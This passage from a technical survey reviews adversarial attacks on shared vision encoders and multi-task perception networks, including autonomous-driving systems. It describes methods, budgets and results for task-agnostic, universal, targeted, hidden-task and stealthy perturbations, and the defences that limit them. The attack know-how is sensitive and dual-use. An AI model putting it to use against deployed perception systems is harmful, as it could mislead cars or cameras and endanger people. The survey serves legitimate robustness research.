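Most of this research concerns four encoders or their close relatives. DINOv2 was trained on images without labels or captions. CLIP, from OpenAI, was trained to give a picture and its caption similar features, so a program can compare any picture with any text. SigLIP, from Google, does the same and supplies the image features for PaliGemma, a vision-language model. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), from Meta, outlines the object a user points to. Its encoder processes the picture, and a small decoder combines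 the resulting features with the user's click or box to draw a mask.

Developers often freeze these encoders to save data and computation. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) points out another reason to freeze them in vision-language models, which is that retraining can break the match the encoder has learned between pictures and words. The paper calls a frozen backbone used for many tasks a single point of failure.

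### Moving the features away from the original

The task-agnostic attack by Pulfer and colleagues needs only the encoder, the picture to be altered and a set of ordinary images.

The program first runs the ordinary images through the encoder and averages their features. It subtracts this average, $\mu$, from all features it computes later. This step, called centring, matters because the attack measures change by *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.

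Suppose an encoder produces two numbers per picture, (10, 1) for a dog and (10, −1) for a bus. Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, because the large first number they share outweighs the difference in the second. If the average is (10, 0), centring the features by subtracting it gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. Centring strengthens the attack more on some real encoders than on others. It lowered the accuracy after the attack only from 0.4 to 0.2 percent on DINOv2, and from 9.2 to 6.2 percent on MAE.

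The attack then looks for the altered picture $x'$ whose centred features point as far away as possible from those of the original $x$:

$$\min_{x'}\ \cos\big(f(x')-\mu,\ f(x)-\mu\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, and colour values run from 0 to 1, so the limit is 8 steps out of 255. Pulfer and colleagues solve this with 50 iterations of projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that Zhang, Dong and Heide used to test their camera filter. In each iteration, the program computes the current picture's features and their similarity to the original features, then uses the gradient to change the colour values slightly to lower that similarity. The projection then returns any value that has moved too far from the original to the nearest permitted value. At the unaltered picture, the similarity is at its maximum and the gradient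 is zero, so in practice the program needs a tiny random change to start. Finally, the program rounds the colours to whole steps, saves the picture as a PNG file and loads it again, so the tests use real image files.

The 40-decibel PSNR requirement is much stricter than the 8-step cap. If every colour value moved by the full 8 steps, the PSNR would be only about 30 decibels. In their later study, Belousov and colleagues used a 3-step cap to get roughly 40 decibels.

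An attacker also has to choose which features to change. DINOv2 produces a *class token*, a list of numbers for the whole picture, and *patch tokens*, one list for each small square of the picture. The attacker can target either kind or both.

### Two heads and one altered picture

Pulfer and colleagues measured the damage by freezing the smallest DINOv2 model, ViT-S, and training a classification head and a segmentation head on Pascal VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs. They compared their attack with two task-specific attacks, one computed through each head. All the attacked pictures had a PSNR of about 40 decibels.

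| Attack | Classification, accuracy | Segmentation, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Task-agnostic, class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Task-agnostic, patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Task-agnostic, both | 2.0% | 13.3 |
| Aimed at classification only | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Aimed at segmentation only | 40.6% | 9.2 |

Moving the patch tokens did almost as much damage to each task as an attack designed for that task. Pulfer and colleagues express this as *relative efficiency*, the performance lost to the task-agnostic attack as a percentage of the performance lost to the task-specific one:

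$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{\text{perf(task-agnostic)} - \text{perf(no attack)}}{\text{perf(task-specific)} - \text{perf(no attack)}}$$

For segmentation and the patch-token attack, this is 100 × (11.6 − 81.4) / (9.2 − 81.4), or about 97 percent. The value can exceed 100 percent because the attack designed for segmentation was evidently not the strongest possible. On the next larger DINOv2, the patch-token attack reached 102 percent, lowering mIoU to 7.5, compared with 8.9 for the segmentation attack.

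Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks transfer poorly to other tasks, but the table supports this in only one direction. The segmentation attack left 40.6 percent of the labels correct, while the classification attack cut segmentation mIoU to 19.8, about as far as the task-agnostic attack on the class token did. In their example pictures, the classification attack left the outlines in the masks nearly unchanged, but the segmentation head assigned them to the wrong class. This may explain the low score, since mIoU counts a perfectly outlined bus labeled "train" as an error. A robot that only has to steer around the object might still be able to use such a mask.

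These results come closer to a count of joint failures than the Google experiment did. The patch-token attack caused almost every picture to be mislabeled, so almost every picture with a ruined mask also had a wrong label. The average mIoU doesn't show exactly how many masks were ruined, but it fell from 81.4 to 11.6, so few masks can have stayed good.

Attacking the last layer, whose output goes to the heads, worked best. Moving the patch tokens of the fifth of DINOv2's twelve layers left accuracy at 72.6 percent. Dispersion reduction, the attack that Lu and colleagues used against Google, usually worked best on a middle layer, but it needed changes that would carry over to unknown networks. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the same encoder that the heads used. They have no explanation for why the middle layers were such poor targets.

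### Search, captions and questions

The same method works on tasks that have no fixed list of classes. In image retrieval, a program compares the features of a query picture with those of a collection and ranks the most similar pictures first. The usual score is again mAP, which here measures how high the correct pictures rank. On easy queries for photographs of Oxford buildings, the attack cut the mAP of the smallest DINOv2 from 82.1 to 0.6. The largest version was somewhat harder to attack, but its mAP still fell from 85.2 to 7.4.

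In *zero-shot* classification, CLIP classifies pictures without a trained head by choosing the class name whose text features best match the picture. The attack reduced its accuracy from 55.95 to 0.03 percent on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes. The correct class was among CLIP's five best guesses for only 0.21 percent of the attacked pictures.

PaliGemma's language model is much larger than its SigLIP encoder, so the attacker can save most of the computation by ignoring the language model. In one example, the attack changed a caption about three leashed dogs near a fire hydrant to one about a cat eating a dead mouse. Over the whole test set, the captions' CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption matches those written by people, fell from 131.4 to 16.4. At 45 decibels, a typical change of 1.4 steps out of 255, the score still fell to 33.0.

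The attack harmed question answering less. At 40 decibels, accuracy fell from 95.9 to 76.0 percent on yes-or-no questions, and from 76.9 to 41.6 percent on questions that are neither yes-or-no nor about numbers. These scores probably understate the damage to the image features, because guessing gets about half the yes-or-no questions right and a language model can answer some questions without the picture. The attack also worked on SAM, but Pulfer and colleagues show this only with example pictures.

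### Other ways to attack a public encoder

Other studies give the attacker different aims or data. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) disturb the inner workings of CLIP, DINOv2 and similar encoders. In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use SAM's encoder to attack models that others have adapted from SAM. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which finds one perturbation that works on many pictures, in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to force a particular wrong answer.

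| Study | What the attacker has | Tasks tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | the encoder and the picture | classification, retrieval, captioning, depth, segmentation | segmentation fell from 42.0 to 0.8 mIoU |
| Qin and colleagues | SAM's encoder, pictures from the task, 40 of SAM's training images | segmentation of shadows, camouflaged objects and objects named in text; road mapping | the share of roads found fell from 67.9 to 20.0% |
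| Zhou and colleagues | the encoder and unrelated pictures | classification, retrieval | one perturbation succeeded in about 76% of cases on average |
| Lei and colleagues | the encoder, a set of pictures and one target picture | classification, retrieval | 61 to 100% of pictures got the attacker's label, depending on the datasets |

The main results in the table aren't a ranking, because the studies used different encoders, scores and perturbation budgets.

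Silva and colleagues target *attention*, the step in which a vision transformer computes a table of weights that set how much information each patch takes from every other patch. The attack multiplies the original weights by the new ones and tries to make the sum of the products small, so the encoder gives little weight to whatever it weighted heavily before. A second part of the loss moves the final features away from their original values.

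Testing the attack's two parts separately showed that different tasks depend on different aspects of the encoder. Disturbing attention alone cut segmentation to 0.8 mIoU, while moving the final features alone cut it to 2.6. For classification, moving the features worked better, with a success rate of about 97 percent compared with about 85 percent for disturbing attention. The researchers argue that segmentation relies on relations between places in the picture, while classification needs only an overall summary. An attacker who doesn't know the task can combine both parts, which worked well on most tasks.

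The combined attack was less effective against depth estimation. It raised the typical error of a DINOv2 depth model from 0.49 to 1.46, while an attack designed for depth raised it to 2.60. By the formula of Pulfer and colleagues, the combined attack's relative efficiency was 46 percent, so a task-agnostic attack can be much less effective than a specialised one.

Silva and colleagues write that a single perturbation is enough to attack all tasks that share a backbone. Their experiments don't quite test this, because they used different datasets for depth and segmentation, used CLIP for retrieval, and allowed changes of 2 steps in some tests and 8 in others. The table by Pulfer and colleagues is better evidence, though it covers only two tasks.

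### One perturbation for every picture, or one chosen answer

The attacks described so far need a new calculation for each picture, which is inconvenient for an attacker who wants to alter thousands of uploads or a live video stream. Zhou and colleagues removed this step by training a small network to produce a single *universal perturbation*, which the attacker can add to any picture.

The training rewards three things: features far from those of the clean pictures, a large difference in fine texture, and a small overall change. The attacker has no labels, so the emphasis on texture guides the training instead. Zhou and colleagues observed that without such guidance, a perturbation may only move a picture's features around within its own class. They reasoned that neural networks rely heavily on texture, so changing it should push the picture out of that class.

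They tested 14 methods of self-supervised learning, in which an encoder learns from images without labels. With a cap of 10 steps, success rates for the universal perturbation ranged from 30 to 97 percent over 224 combinations of encoder, training data and task data. A visible patch covering 3 percent of the picture was more successful, averaging above 90 percent. A patch is also easier to use in the physical world because it can be printed. Retrieval scores fell too, in one case from 81 to 23 mean average precision (mAP).

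The experiments cover less than "downstream-agnostic" in the title implies. All the encoders were ResNet-18 networks, which are much smaller than DINOv2 or SAM, and none of the experiments tested detection or segmentation.

Lei and colleagues returned to a separate perturbation for each picture because they wanted to control the answer. The attacker selects a "threat image", say of a sheep, and trains a network to alter other pictures so that the encoder gives them nearly the same features as the sheep picture. The attacker still doesn't need to know the heads, because any head gives the same answer for two pictures with the same features.

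For a system with several tasks, this could be worse than random errors. An untargeted attack may produce a label and a mask that contradict each other, which a program could detect by comparing them. If all the features match those of a real photograph, the heads' outputs should all fit the same false scene, as they would after a successful image-scaling attack. However, Lei and colleagues tested only classification and retrieval. Fooling a segmentation head this way would require matching the features of every patch, which is harder to do within a small perturbation budget.

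The attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time in most settings, but those settings were easy. Most of the encoders were again ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures that Quiring and Rieck used to hide backdoors. The attack on CLIP is more relevant to current products, and it gave between 68 and 100 percent of the altered pictures the label of the threat image.

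### When developers adapt the encoder

All of this assumes that the victim uses the encoder exactly as published. Many developers adapt it first, and Pulfer and colleagues tested two ways of doing so. *Full fine-tuning* continues the training and can change every weight. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a cheaper method that leaves each original table of weights $W$ as it is and adds a correction made from two thin tables:

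$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. This experiment uses a rank of 8, so $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, and the developer trains only 12,288 numbers, about 2 percent as many.

The researchers adapted three encoders to ImageNet classification. They computed the task-agnostic attack on the published versions and fed the altered pictures to the adapted ones. These are the accuracies on the attacked pictures, which came from ten easy ImageNet classes:

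| Encoder | Frozen | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA hardly helped, while full fine-tuning removed most of the damage. The fully fine-tuned model scored 92.4 percent under attack, compared with 90.5 percent for the frozen DINOv2 on clean pictures. This suggests an almost complete recovery, though a proper comparison would need the fine-tuned model's own score on clean pictures.

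As Cavagnero and colleagues pointed out, an encoder fully fine-tuned for one task can no longer serve the others, so a developer who protects a multi-task system this way has to give up the shared stage. Using a separate LoRA correction for each task is worse, because the system has to run the encoder once per task and, according to these results, the copies still share their weakness.

Other attacks, both earlier and later, reportedly did better against adapted encoders. Zhou and colleagues report that AdvEncoder still performed very well after full fine-tuning. Lei and colleagues let the encoder's weights change during training on STL10, a small ten-class picture set, and still got their chosen label for 84 to 100 percent of the pictures on average, depending on the encoder. They attribute this to how little a pre-trained encoder changes during such training. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness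 Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), which proposes a defence, also assumes that attacks can survive fine-tuning.

The strongest evidence on realistic models comes from Qin and colleagues. An ordinary attack searches for one altered picture, and even a slight change to the encoder may make it fail. Qin and colleagues instead search for four altered pictures such that any mixture of them also moves the features far from the original. They try to make this region of mixtures as large as possible. They build four such regions and draw the final attack picture from them at random. The success of a picture from a large region of successful attacks should depend less on the encoder's exact weights.

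The attack also steers the altered features towards the average of 40 images from SAM's own training data. On a model that finds shadows, the error rate was 1.0 percent without an attack, 6.3 percent with the attack but without this steering, and 13.2 percent with the complete attack. The shadow model still classified most of the pixels correctly under the complete attack.

Performance fell further in other adapted models. The share of roads that a mapping model found in aerial pictures fell from 67.9 to 20.0 percent. Grounded SAM, which segments objects described in words, fell from 51.3 to 28.9 mAP. The 12.7 percent improvement advertised in the paper is the relative gain over the next-best attack on the road model, under which the model still found 23.0 percent of the roads. It is not the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded.

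Qin and colleagues say their targets included an original, an adapter-tuned and a fully fine-tuned SAM encoder. The shadow and camouflage models used adapters and Grounded SAM is the zero-shot model, so the fully fine-tuned encoder appears to be the one in the road model, where the attack worked well. Even a standard momentum attack on SAM's encoder reduced road recall to 34.1 percent. Attacking all of SAM, including its decoder, reduced recall only to 47.1 percent. They suggest that such an attack fits the original model too closely to work on others.

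These results are compatible with the recovery to 92.4 percent. Qin and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10 steps, which guarantees a PSNR of only 28 decibels, and nobody ran their attack against the fine-tuned DINOv2 at 40 decibels. The protection probably also depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which is far larger than STL10, so a developer who fine-tunes briefly on a small dataset may not get the protection shown in the table.

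### From one encoder family to another

An attacker may also not know which encoder a product uses. Pulfer and colleagues computed attacks on 18 encoders and tested each attack on the other 17. At 40 decibels, few attacks transferred. Attacks transferred somewhat more often between large and small versions of the same encoder, but still not reliably, and the researchers found no clear pattern.

The attacks were more effective with larger changes and a better search method. In a further test, the researchers lowered the PSNR to 32 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 6.4 steps instead of 2.5, and computed the attacks on iBOT, an encoder related to DINOv2. DINOv2 still classified 85.5 percent of the pictures correctly when the attacks used PGD, but only 39.2 percent when they used the *structure invariant attack* (SIA).

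In every round, SIA makes several copies of the picture, cuts each into blocks, and changes each block at random, for instance by flipping, rotating or resizing it. It then averages the gradients over all the copies. A perturbation that works on many distorted versions depends less on the details of one encoder. Both attacks had the same PSNR, so the improvement from 85.5 to 39.2 percent is due to the search method, not to a larger change to the picture.

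Other results on transfer are mixed. With a budget of 2 steps, the CLIP attack by Silva and colleagues caused only 2 to 6 percent of text searches to fail on three other models, including a CLIP with a different type of encoder. They regard transfer as an open problem. The targeted attack by Lei and colleagues transferred to other encoders in 56 to 81 percent of cases on average, depending on the source encoder. But rates for individual pairs of source and target ranged from 4 to almost 100 percent, and all the encoders had the same architecture and were trained on the same small dataset. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025), which studies transfer from CLIP to specialised versions of it, argues that existing attacks have difficulty covering both coarse and fine-grained tasks.

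Not knowing which encoder a product uses hinders an attacker considerably at 40 decibels, but less if the attacker can accept more visible changes to the image. Developers remove this obstacle if they name the encoder in the product's documentation.

### Changes to the picture on its way to the encoder

Another weakness of the attack by Pulfer and colleagues is that it doesn't withstand changes such as resizing or flipping. They acknowledge this and see it as a limit on the attack's use in the real world, where almost every system resizes its input.

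A better search method might remove this limit, and Belousov and colleagues provide a partial test. They attacked DINOv2 with PGD and with SIA, at about 40 decibels, and then altered the attacked pictures before the encoder received them. Their retrieval test is the relevant one for shared encoders, because there the attack used only the features. For classification and segmentation, they attacked through the heads. The retrieval scores, in mAP, were:

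| Change before the encoder | No attack | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Horizontal flip | 85.5 | 82.0 | 4.0 |
| JPEG compression | 84.6 | 82.7 | 12.8 |
| Blur | 82.1 | 81.6 | 75.0 |

Flipping the image almost completely undid the PGD attack, as Pulfer and colleagues had warned, but did almost nothing against SIA, which had been optimized using flipped blocks. JPEG compression was also much less effective against SIA than against PGD. Even when the attacked image was not flipped or compressed, SIA was the stronger attack on PaliGemma, cutting accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 71.0 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for PGD.

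Of the three changes in the table, only blurring still protected retrieval against SIA. The researchers also tested reducing each colour channel to three levels, which left 70.4 mAP. It is unclear how well blurring would work against an attacker who expected it, because the random changes that Belousov and colleagues list for SIA don't include blurring. Blurring also lowered segmentation on clean pictures from 79.3 to 71.2 mIoU, so a system that blurs every input to protect one task makes another worse.

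Belousov and colleagues didn't test resizing on its own, although it is the change attacked pictures are most likely to undergo. SIA resizes blocks during its calculation, which may help the attack survive resizing. An attacker who knows the resizer can more directly include it in the calculation and obtain the gradient for the full-size picture. Gao and colleagues exploited the resizer in a similar way against classifiers.

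## One network trained for several tasks

A developer can train the backbone and heads together as one network, instead of accepting the features computed by a downloaded, frozen encoder. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) attacked one such network, OmniDet, which processes pictures from the wide-angle cameras around a car. Its ResNet-18 backbone computes the features once for four heads, which estimate distances, segment the scene, mark moving objects, and detect pedestrians, vehicles, riders, traffic signs and traffic lights.

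Training such a network lowers a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{all} = \sum_{c=1}^{M} \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_c$$

$M$ is the number of tasks, $\mathcal{L}_c$ the loss of task $c$ and $\lambda_c$ its weight. Every task's errors therefore shape the backbone. This could make the network more secure, because features that suit four tasks may be harder to corrupt than features tuned to one, or less secure, because a single perturbation may spoil them for all four. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) were the first to study this. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, they concluded that training a network on more tasks makes it more robust to attack.

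### Gradients that partly cancel

An attacker who wants all the tasks to fail can try to raise the average of their losses. The attack then follows the average of the tasks' gradients, and Mao and colleagues argue that these gradients partly cancel each other out.

Suppose a network performs depth estimation and segmentation on a two-pixel image, and the gradient is (3, 4) for the depth loss and (3, −4) for the segmentation loss. Brightening the first pixel by one unit raises both losses by 3, but brightening the second by one unit raises the depth loss by 4 and lowers the segmentation loss by 4. Both gradients have length 5, so a change of length 1 can raise either loss by 5 if the attacker ignores the other. The average gradient is (3, 0), so a change of length 1 can raise the average loss by at most 3.

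Mao and colleagues define *adversarial vulnerability* as the largest change in the combined loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over the dataset. Their theorem relates this vulnerability $V$ to the number of tasks and to the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between the gradients of tasks $i$ and $j$:

$$V \propto \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\Big(1+\frac{2}{M}\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\Big)}$$

The sum runs over every pair of tasks. The correlation is the covariance of the two gradients divided by the variance of one of them. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated.

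The theorem assumes that the perturbation is small enough for the loss to change in proportion to it, that all tasks have the same weight $1/M$, and that each gradient averages to zero over the dataset. The budget limits the perturbation's ordinary length (the L2 norm), not the largest change to any one colour value. The paper calls the gradients independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), which contradicts the correlations in its formula. The proof needs the gradients to have the same typical size, but not to be independent.

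If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes much simpler. There are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so the sum is $\rho M(M-1)/2$, and multiplying it by $2/M$ gives $(M-1)\rho$. Compared with a single task, the vulnerability changes by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

For four tasks, this factor is 0.5 at ρ = 0, 0.79 at ρ = 0.5 and 1 at ρ = 1, where the four tasks are in effect one. Correlation also limits how far adding tasks can lower the factor. At ρ = 0.5, it never falls below 0.71, however many tasks the network has. In the two-pixel example, the correlation is −0.28, so the factor is 0.6, which gives the drop from 5 to 3.

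The decrease in vulnerability depends on averaging the losses. Adding them instead makes four uncorrelated tasks twice as vulnerable as one, because the sum is four times the average.

### How much the extra tasks helped

Mao and colleagues tested their idea on street scenes from Cityscapes and indoor scenes from Taskonomy. They capped the change to each colour value, as most studies in earlier sections did, although the theorem uses the L2 norm.

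They first attacked all of a network's tasks together. On Cityscapes, PGD reduced segmentation to 15.75 mIoU in a network trained for segmentation alone, to 16.01 in one that also estimated depth, and to 16.36 in one that also reconstructed the input image. Without an attack, the three networks scored between 44.77 and 46.53. The extra tasks therefore raised the score under attack by about half a point, compared with a loss of roughly 30 points, even though the attacker had to divide the budget between several tasks in the larger networks.

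They then attacked one task at a time. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the attacker follows a single gradient, with no others to cancel it, so any benefit has to come from better features. With a cap of 4 steps and 100 rounds of PGD, segmentation fell from 48.58 to 10.15 mIoU in the single-task network and to 11.22 in the best network with a second task. The depth error rose from 1.80 to 10.80 in a depth-only network and reached 9.69 in a network that also learned segmentation.

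On Taskonomy, the researchers trained 110 networks, each on a main task and a second task. In 90 of them, the main task did better under attack than in a single-task network, by an average of about 10 percent. But the researchers tried two weights for each second task and kept the one that gave better results under attack. The single-task networks had no equivalent selection step, so the comparison favours multi-task training.

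Adding a task helped less than *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from attacked pictures. Under Houdini, an attack that targets the mIoU score directly, the ordinary single-task network scored 5.04. Adversarial training raised this to 17.05, and adding a second task raised it to 19.45. However, adversarial training lowered the single-task network's score on clean pictures from 48.58 to 41.95.

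### A retest with 935 networks

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, 2021) repeated the work on Taskonomy with 935 networks covering combinations of 11 tasks. They confirmed that adding tasks helps against attacks with a small L2 budget. When they instead capped the change to each colour value, adding tasks no longer reliably helped, whether the attacker aimed at one task or at all of them. Nor did it reliably help with budgets above 4 steps or with larger backbones. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80 percent of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts.

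In the study's results for 20 pairs of tasks, with the two tasks weighted equally and the main task attacked, the second task reduced the damage in 11 pairs and increased it in nine. Whatever the second task was, segmentation became more vulnerable, while edge detection and the estimation of *surface normals*, the directions in which surfaces face, became less vulnerable.

Ghamizi and colleagues attribute such differences to the vulnerability of the individual tasks. They derived an upper limit on how much vulnerability can grow when the attacker targets one more task. With equal weights, the limit depends on the sizes of the new task's gradient and the largest existing gradient, but not on the number of tasks. In their experiments, vulnerability rose most when they added segmentation.

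They also tried to protect networks by changing the weights of the tasks during training. The table shows the results for depth estimation with segmentation as the second task. Each value is the increase in depth error under attack, relative to the error on clean pictures, so 5.74 means a 574 percent increase.

| Attack on depth | Equal weights | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.74 | 1.25 |
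| Weighted gradient attack | 12.86 | 12.66 |
| Auto-PGD | 17.17 | 18.27 |

The optimised weights appeared to prevent most of the damage from PGD, but not from the two stronger attacks. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs. The weighted gradient attack, which Ghamizi and colleagues designed, rebalances the tasks' gradients in every round. The researchers attribute the apparent protection to *gradient masking*, in which a network's gradients fail to lead the attack to harmful perturbations that still exist.

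Mao and colleagues didn't use Auto-PGD, so masking may also explain part of their gains. The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do, since Mao and colleagues ran most of their single-task attacks with a cap of 4 steps, and Ghamizi and colleagues found the benefit unreliable above that cap.

The retest supported a narrower claim, that carefully chosen extra tasks can help. Ghamizi and colleagues write that every single-task network in their comparison had a less vulnerable multi-task counterpart, even under the stronger attacks. Their Auto-PGD figures support this well for depth and surface normals. But for segmentation, the best extra task improved the value only from 0.89 to 0.88, and for edge detection, every extra task made it worse. *GAT* (2023) later combined chosen tasks with adversarial training. On CheXpert, a medical imaging dataset, its score under attack rose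 from 50 to 83 percent, where guessing scores 50.

### Damage that spreads through the backbone

*Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attack on one task spreads more easily when tasks share more layers, which the two studies above did not test. It used NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, with segmentation, depth and surface normals as the tasks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attacked one task at a time and divided the average damage to the other two by the damage to the attacked one. For attacks on segmentation, this ratio was 0.02 when the tasks ran on separate networks and 0.46 when they shared the whole backbone. It rose from 0.17 to 0.53 for attacks on surface normals, but only from 0.08 to 0.15 for attacks on depth.

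The researchers also designed an attack on all tasks at once. Simply adding up the gradients works badly, because the task with the largest gradients, here segmentation, determines the direction. Their attack instead changes each colour value in the direction

$$\beta = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{\mathcal{L}_i}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

Dividing by the current loss gives a task less weight as its loss grows, so the attack shifts towards tasks that still work.

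With a cap of 8 steps, this attack worsened the scores on NYUv2 by an average of 73 percent when the tasks ran on separate networks, and by 80 to 103 percent on the seven networks with shared layers in the comparison. (An average can exceed 100 percent because an error can more than double.) On a second dataset, Tiny-Taskonomy, the damage was greater for separate networks, at 274 percent, than for networks with shared layers, at 196 to 263 percent. Sharing layers makes damage spread more easily, but it doesn't always increase the total.

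These averages can also mislead because damage to one task can dominate them. In the fully shared network on NYUv2, an attack on depth alone produced an average of 106 percent, compared with 89 percent for the balanced attack. Attacks on depth hardly spread to the other tasks, so most of that damage must have been to depth.

Sobh and colleagues measured how attacking one task in the driving network affected the others. They attacked one task at a time on 100 test pictures, with full knowledge of the network. They used both untargeted attacks, meant to cause any error, and targeted attacks, meant to cause a particular one.

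| Attack | Distance error | Segmentation, mIoU | Motion, mIoU | Detection, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, untargeted | 0.126 | −14.0% | −3.1% | −13.4% |
| Distance, near objects made to seem far | 0.288 | −40.0% | −4.4% | −38.9% |
| Segmentation, untargeted | 0.032 | −86.8% | −5.0% | −37.6% |
| Motion, untargeted | 0.018 | −11.1% | −25.9% | −18.9% |
| Detection, untargeted | 0.012 | −5.1% | −2.1% | −39.8% |

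The distance error measures how far the network's estimate departs from its own estimate on the clean picture, so it is zero without an attack. The attack that made near objects seem far reduced the detection score almost as much as the untargeted attack on detection did. A car under this attack would misjudge distances and also miss objects. But attacking detection barely affected the distance estimates. Attacks on other tasks affected the motion head least. Sobh and colleagues attribute this to its use of two frames, only one of which they had altered.

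The rows don't rank the attacks fairly, because the researchers reported no common budget and chose the settings by trial on three pictures. The researchers didn't attack several tasks jointly, so the losses outside the attacked task are side effects, whereas Mao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also deliberately damaged several tasks at once. All three studies report average scores for each task, which don't show how often every head failed on the same picture.

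Blurring the attacked pictures protected some tasks better than others. It cut the error caused by the near-to-far attack from 0.288 to 0.031, but detection was still 33 percent below its normal score. Blurring clean pictures lowered the detection score by about as much, 34 percent, but the segmentation score by only 4 percent. Belousov and colleagues also found in their tests that using one filter for all tasks helped some and harmed others.

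All these attacks changed stored images, not the scene in front of a camera. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested printed patches in real indoor and outdoor scenes. It targeted object detectors, so the results don't show whether a patch would also cause errors in the distance or segmentation head of a shared network.

### Attacks on a task the attacker can't access

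The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) raised the question of whether an attacker could use one task to craft an input against another. In *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) instead applied multi-task learning to the attack itself. They trained a network that generates perturbations, with one encoder for all tasks and a separate decoder for each. Sharing the encoder saves storage and computation, but the method produces a separate altered picture for each task rather than one that fools every head.

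*Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the survey's question. Its example is an entrance camera that openly identifies people and secretly estimates their age and gender. The attacker has the backbone and access to the visible heads, but no access to the hidden head and no labelled data for its task. This is realistic if the developer used a public backbone unchanged.

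The attack exploits *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a network to lose a skill when further training leaves that skill out. The attacker copies the backbone $B$ and continues training the copy on the visible tasks alone. The new version, $B'$, gradually loses the information that only the hidden task needs. The attacker then looks for a small perturbation $\eta$ that makes the original backbone produce the forgetful version's features:

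$$\min_{\eta}\ \|B(x+\eta)-B'(x)\|$$

The hidden head receives features that no longer suit it, while the visible heads still work. Zhe and colleagues report that their attack damages hidden tasks at least 20 percent more than earlier attacks that need no access to the target, with limited effect on the visible tasks. They tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and DeepFashion, a set of clothing pictures. Both datasets involve classification, so the result may not carry over to tasks that predict distances or bounding boxes.

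An attacker can also try to find out which tasks a network has learned. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes a way to infer whether a network was trained on a given task, using only queries to its shared features and as few as four samples per task.

### Average loss and the failure of one task

Mao and colleagues suggest that if an attacker defeats one of a car's tasks, the others can still help prevent an accident. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it limits the average loss, not the loss of any single task.

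In the two-pixel example, an attacker who cares only about depth would change the pixels by 0.6 and 0.8. This uses the same budget and raises the depth loss by 5, which is the most the budget allows and as much as if the network had no other task. The segmentation loss changes by 3 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −1.4, so segmentation improves. The average loss therefore rises by only 1.8, compared with 3 for the joint attack, which makes this the weaker attack by the theorem's measure.

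Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, turned this possibility into a method. It raises the loss of a chosen task $t$ on the condition that no other loss increases:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{t}(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_i(x+\delta)\le \mathcal{L}_i(x)\ \text{ for all } i\ne t$$

The attack gives the chosen task's loss a positive weight and the other tasks' losses negative weights. After each step, it compares each of the other losses with the loss on the clean picture and strengthens the negative weight if the loss has grown. The attacker needs full access to the network and the correct answers for all tasks. Guo, Zhang and colleagues report that the attack badly degraded the chosen task on NYUv2 and Cityscapes without harming the others, even when the network had undergone adversarial training.

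The shared backbone thus spreads damage across tasks when the attacker doesn't try to contain it, but an attacker can also spare some tasks. Whether widespread or contained damage is worse depends on how the car uses the heads' outputs. Comparing those outputs may expose an attack that misleads only one head, but the heads only partly duplicate each other's work. For example, a correct mask of a pedestrian doesn't fix a wrong estimate of the pedestrian's distance.

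## Encoders with a planted backdoor

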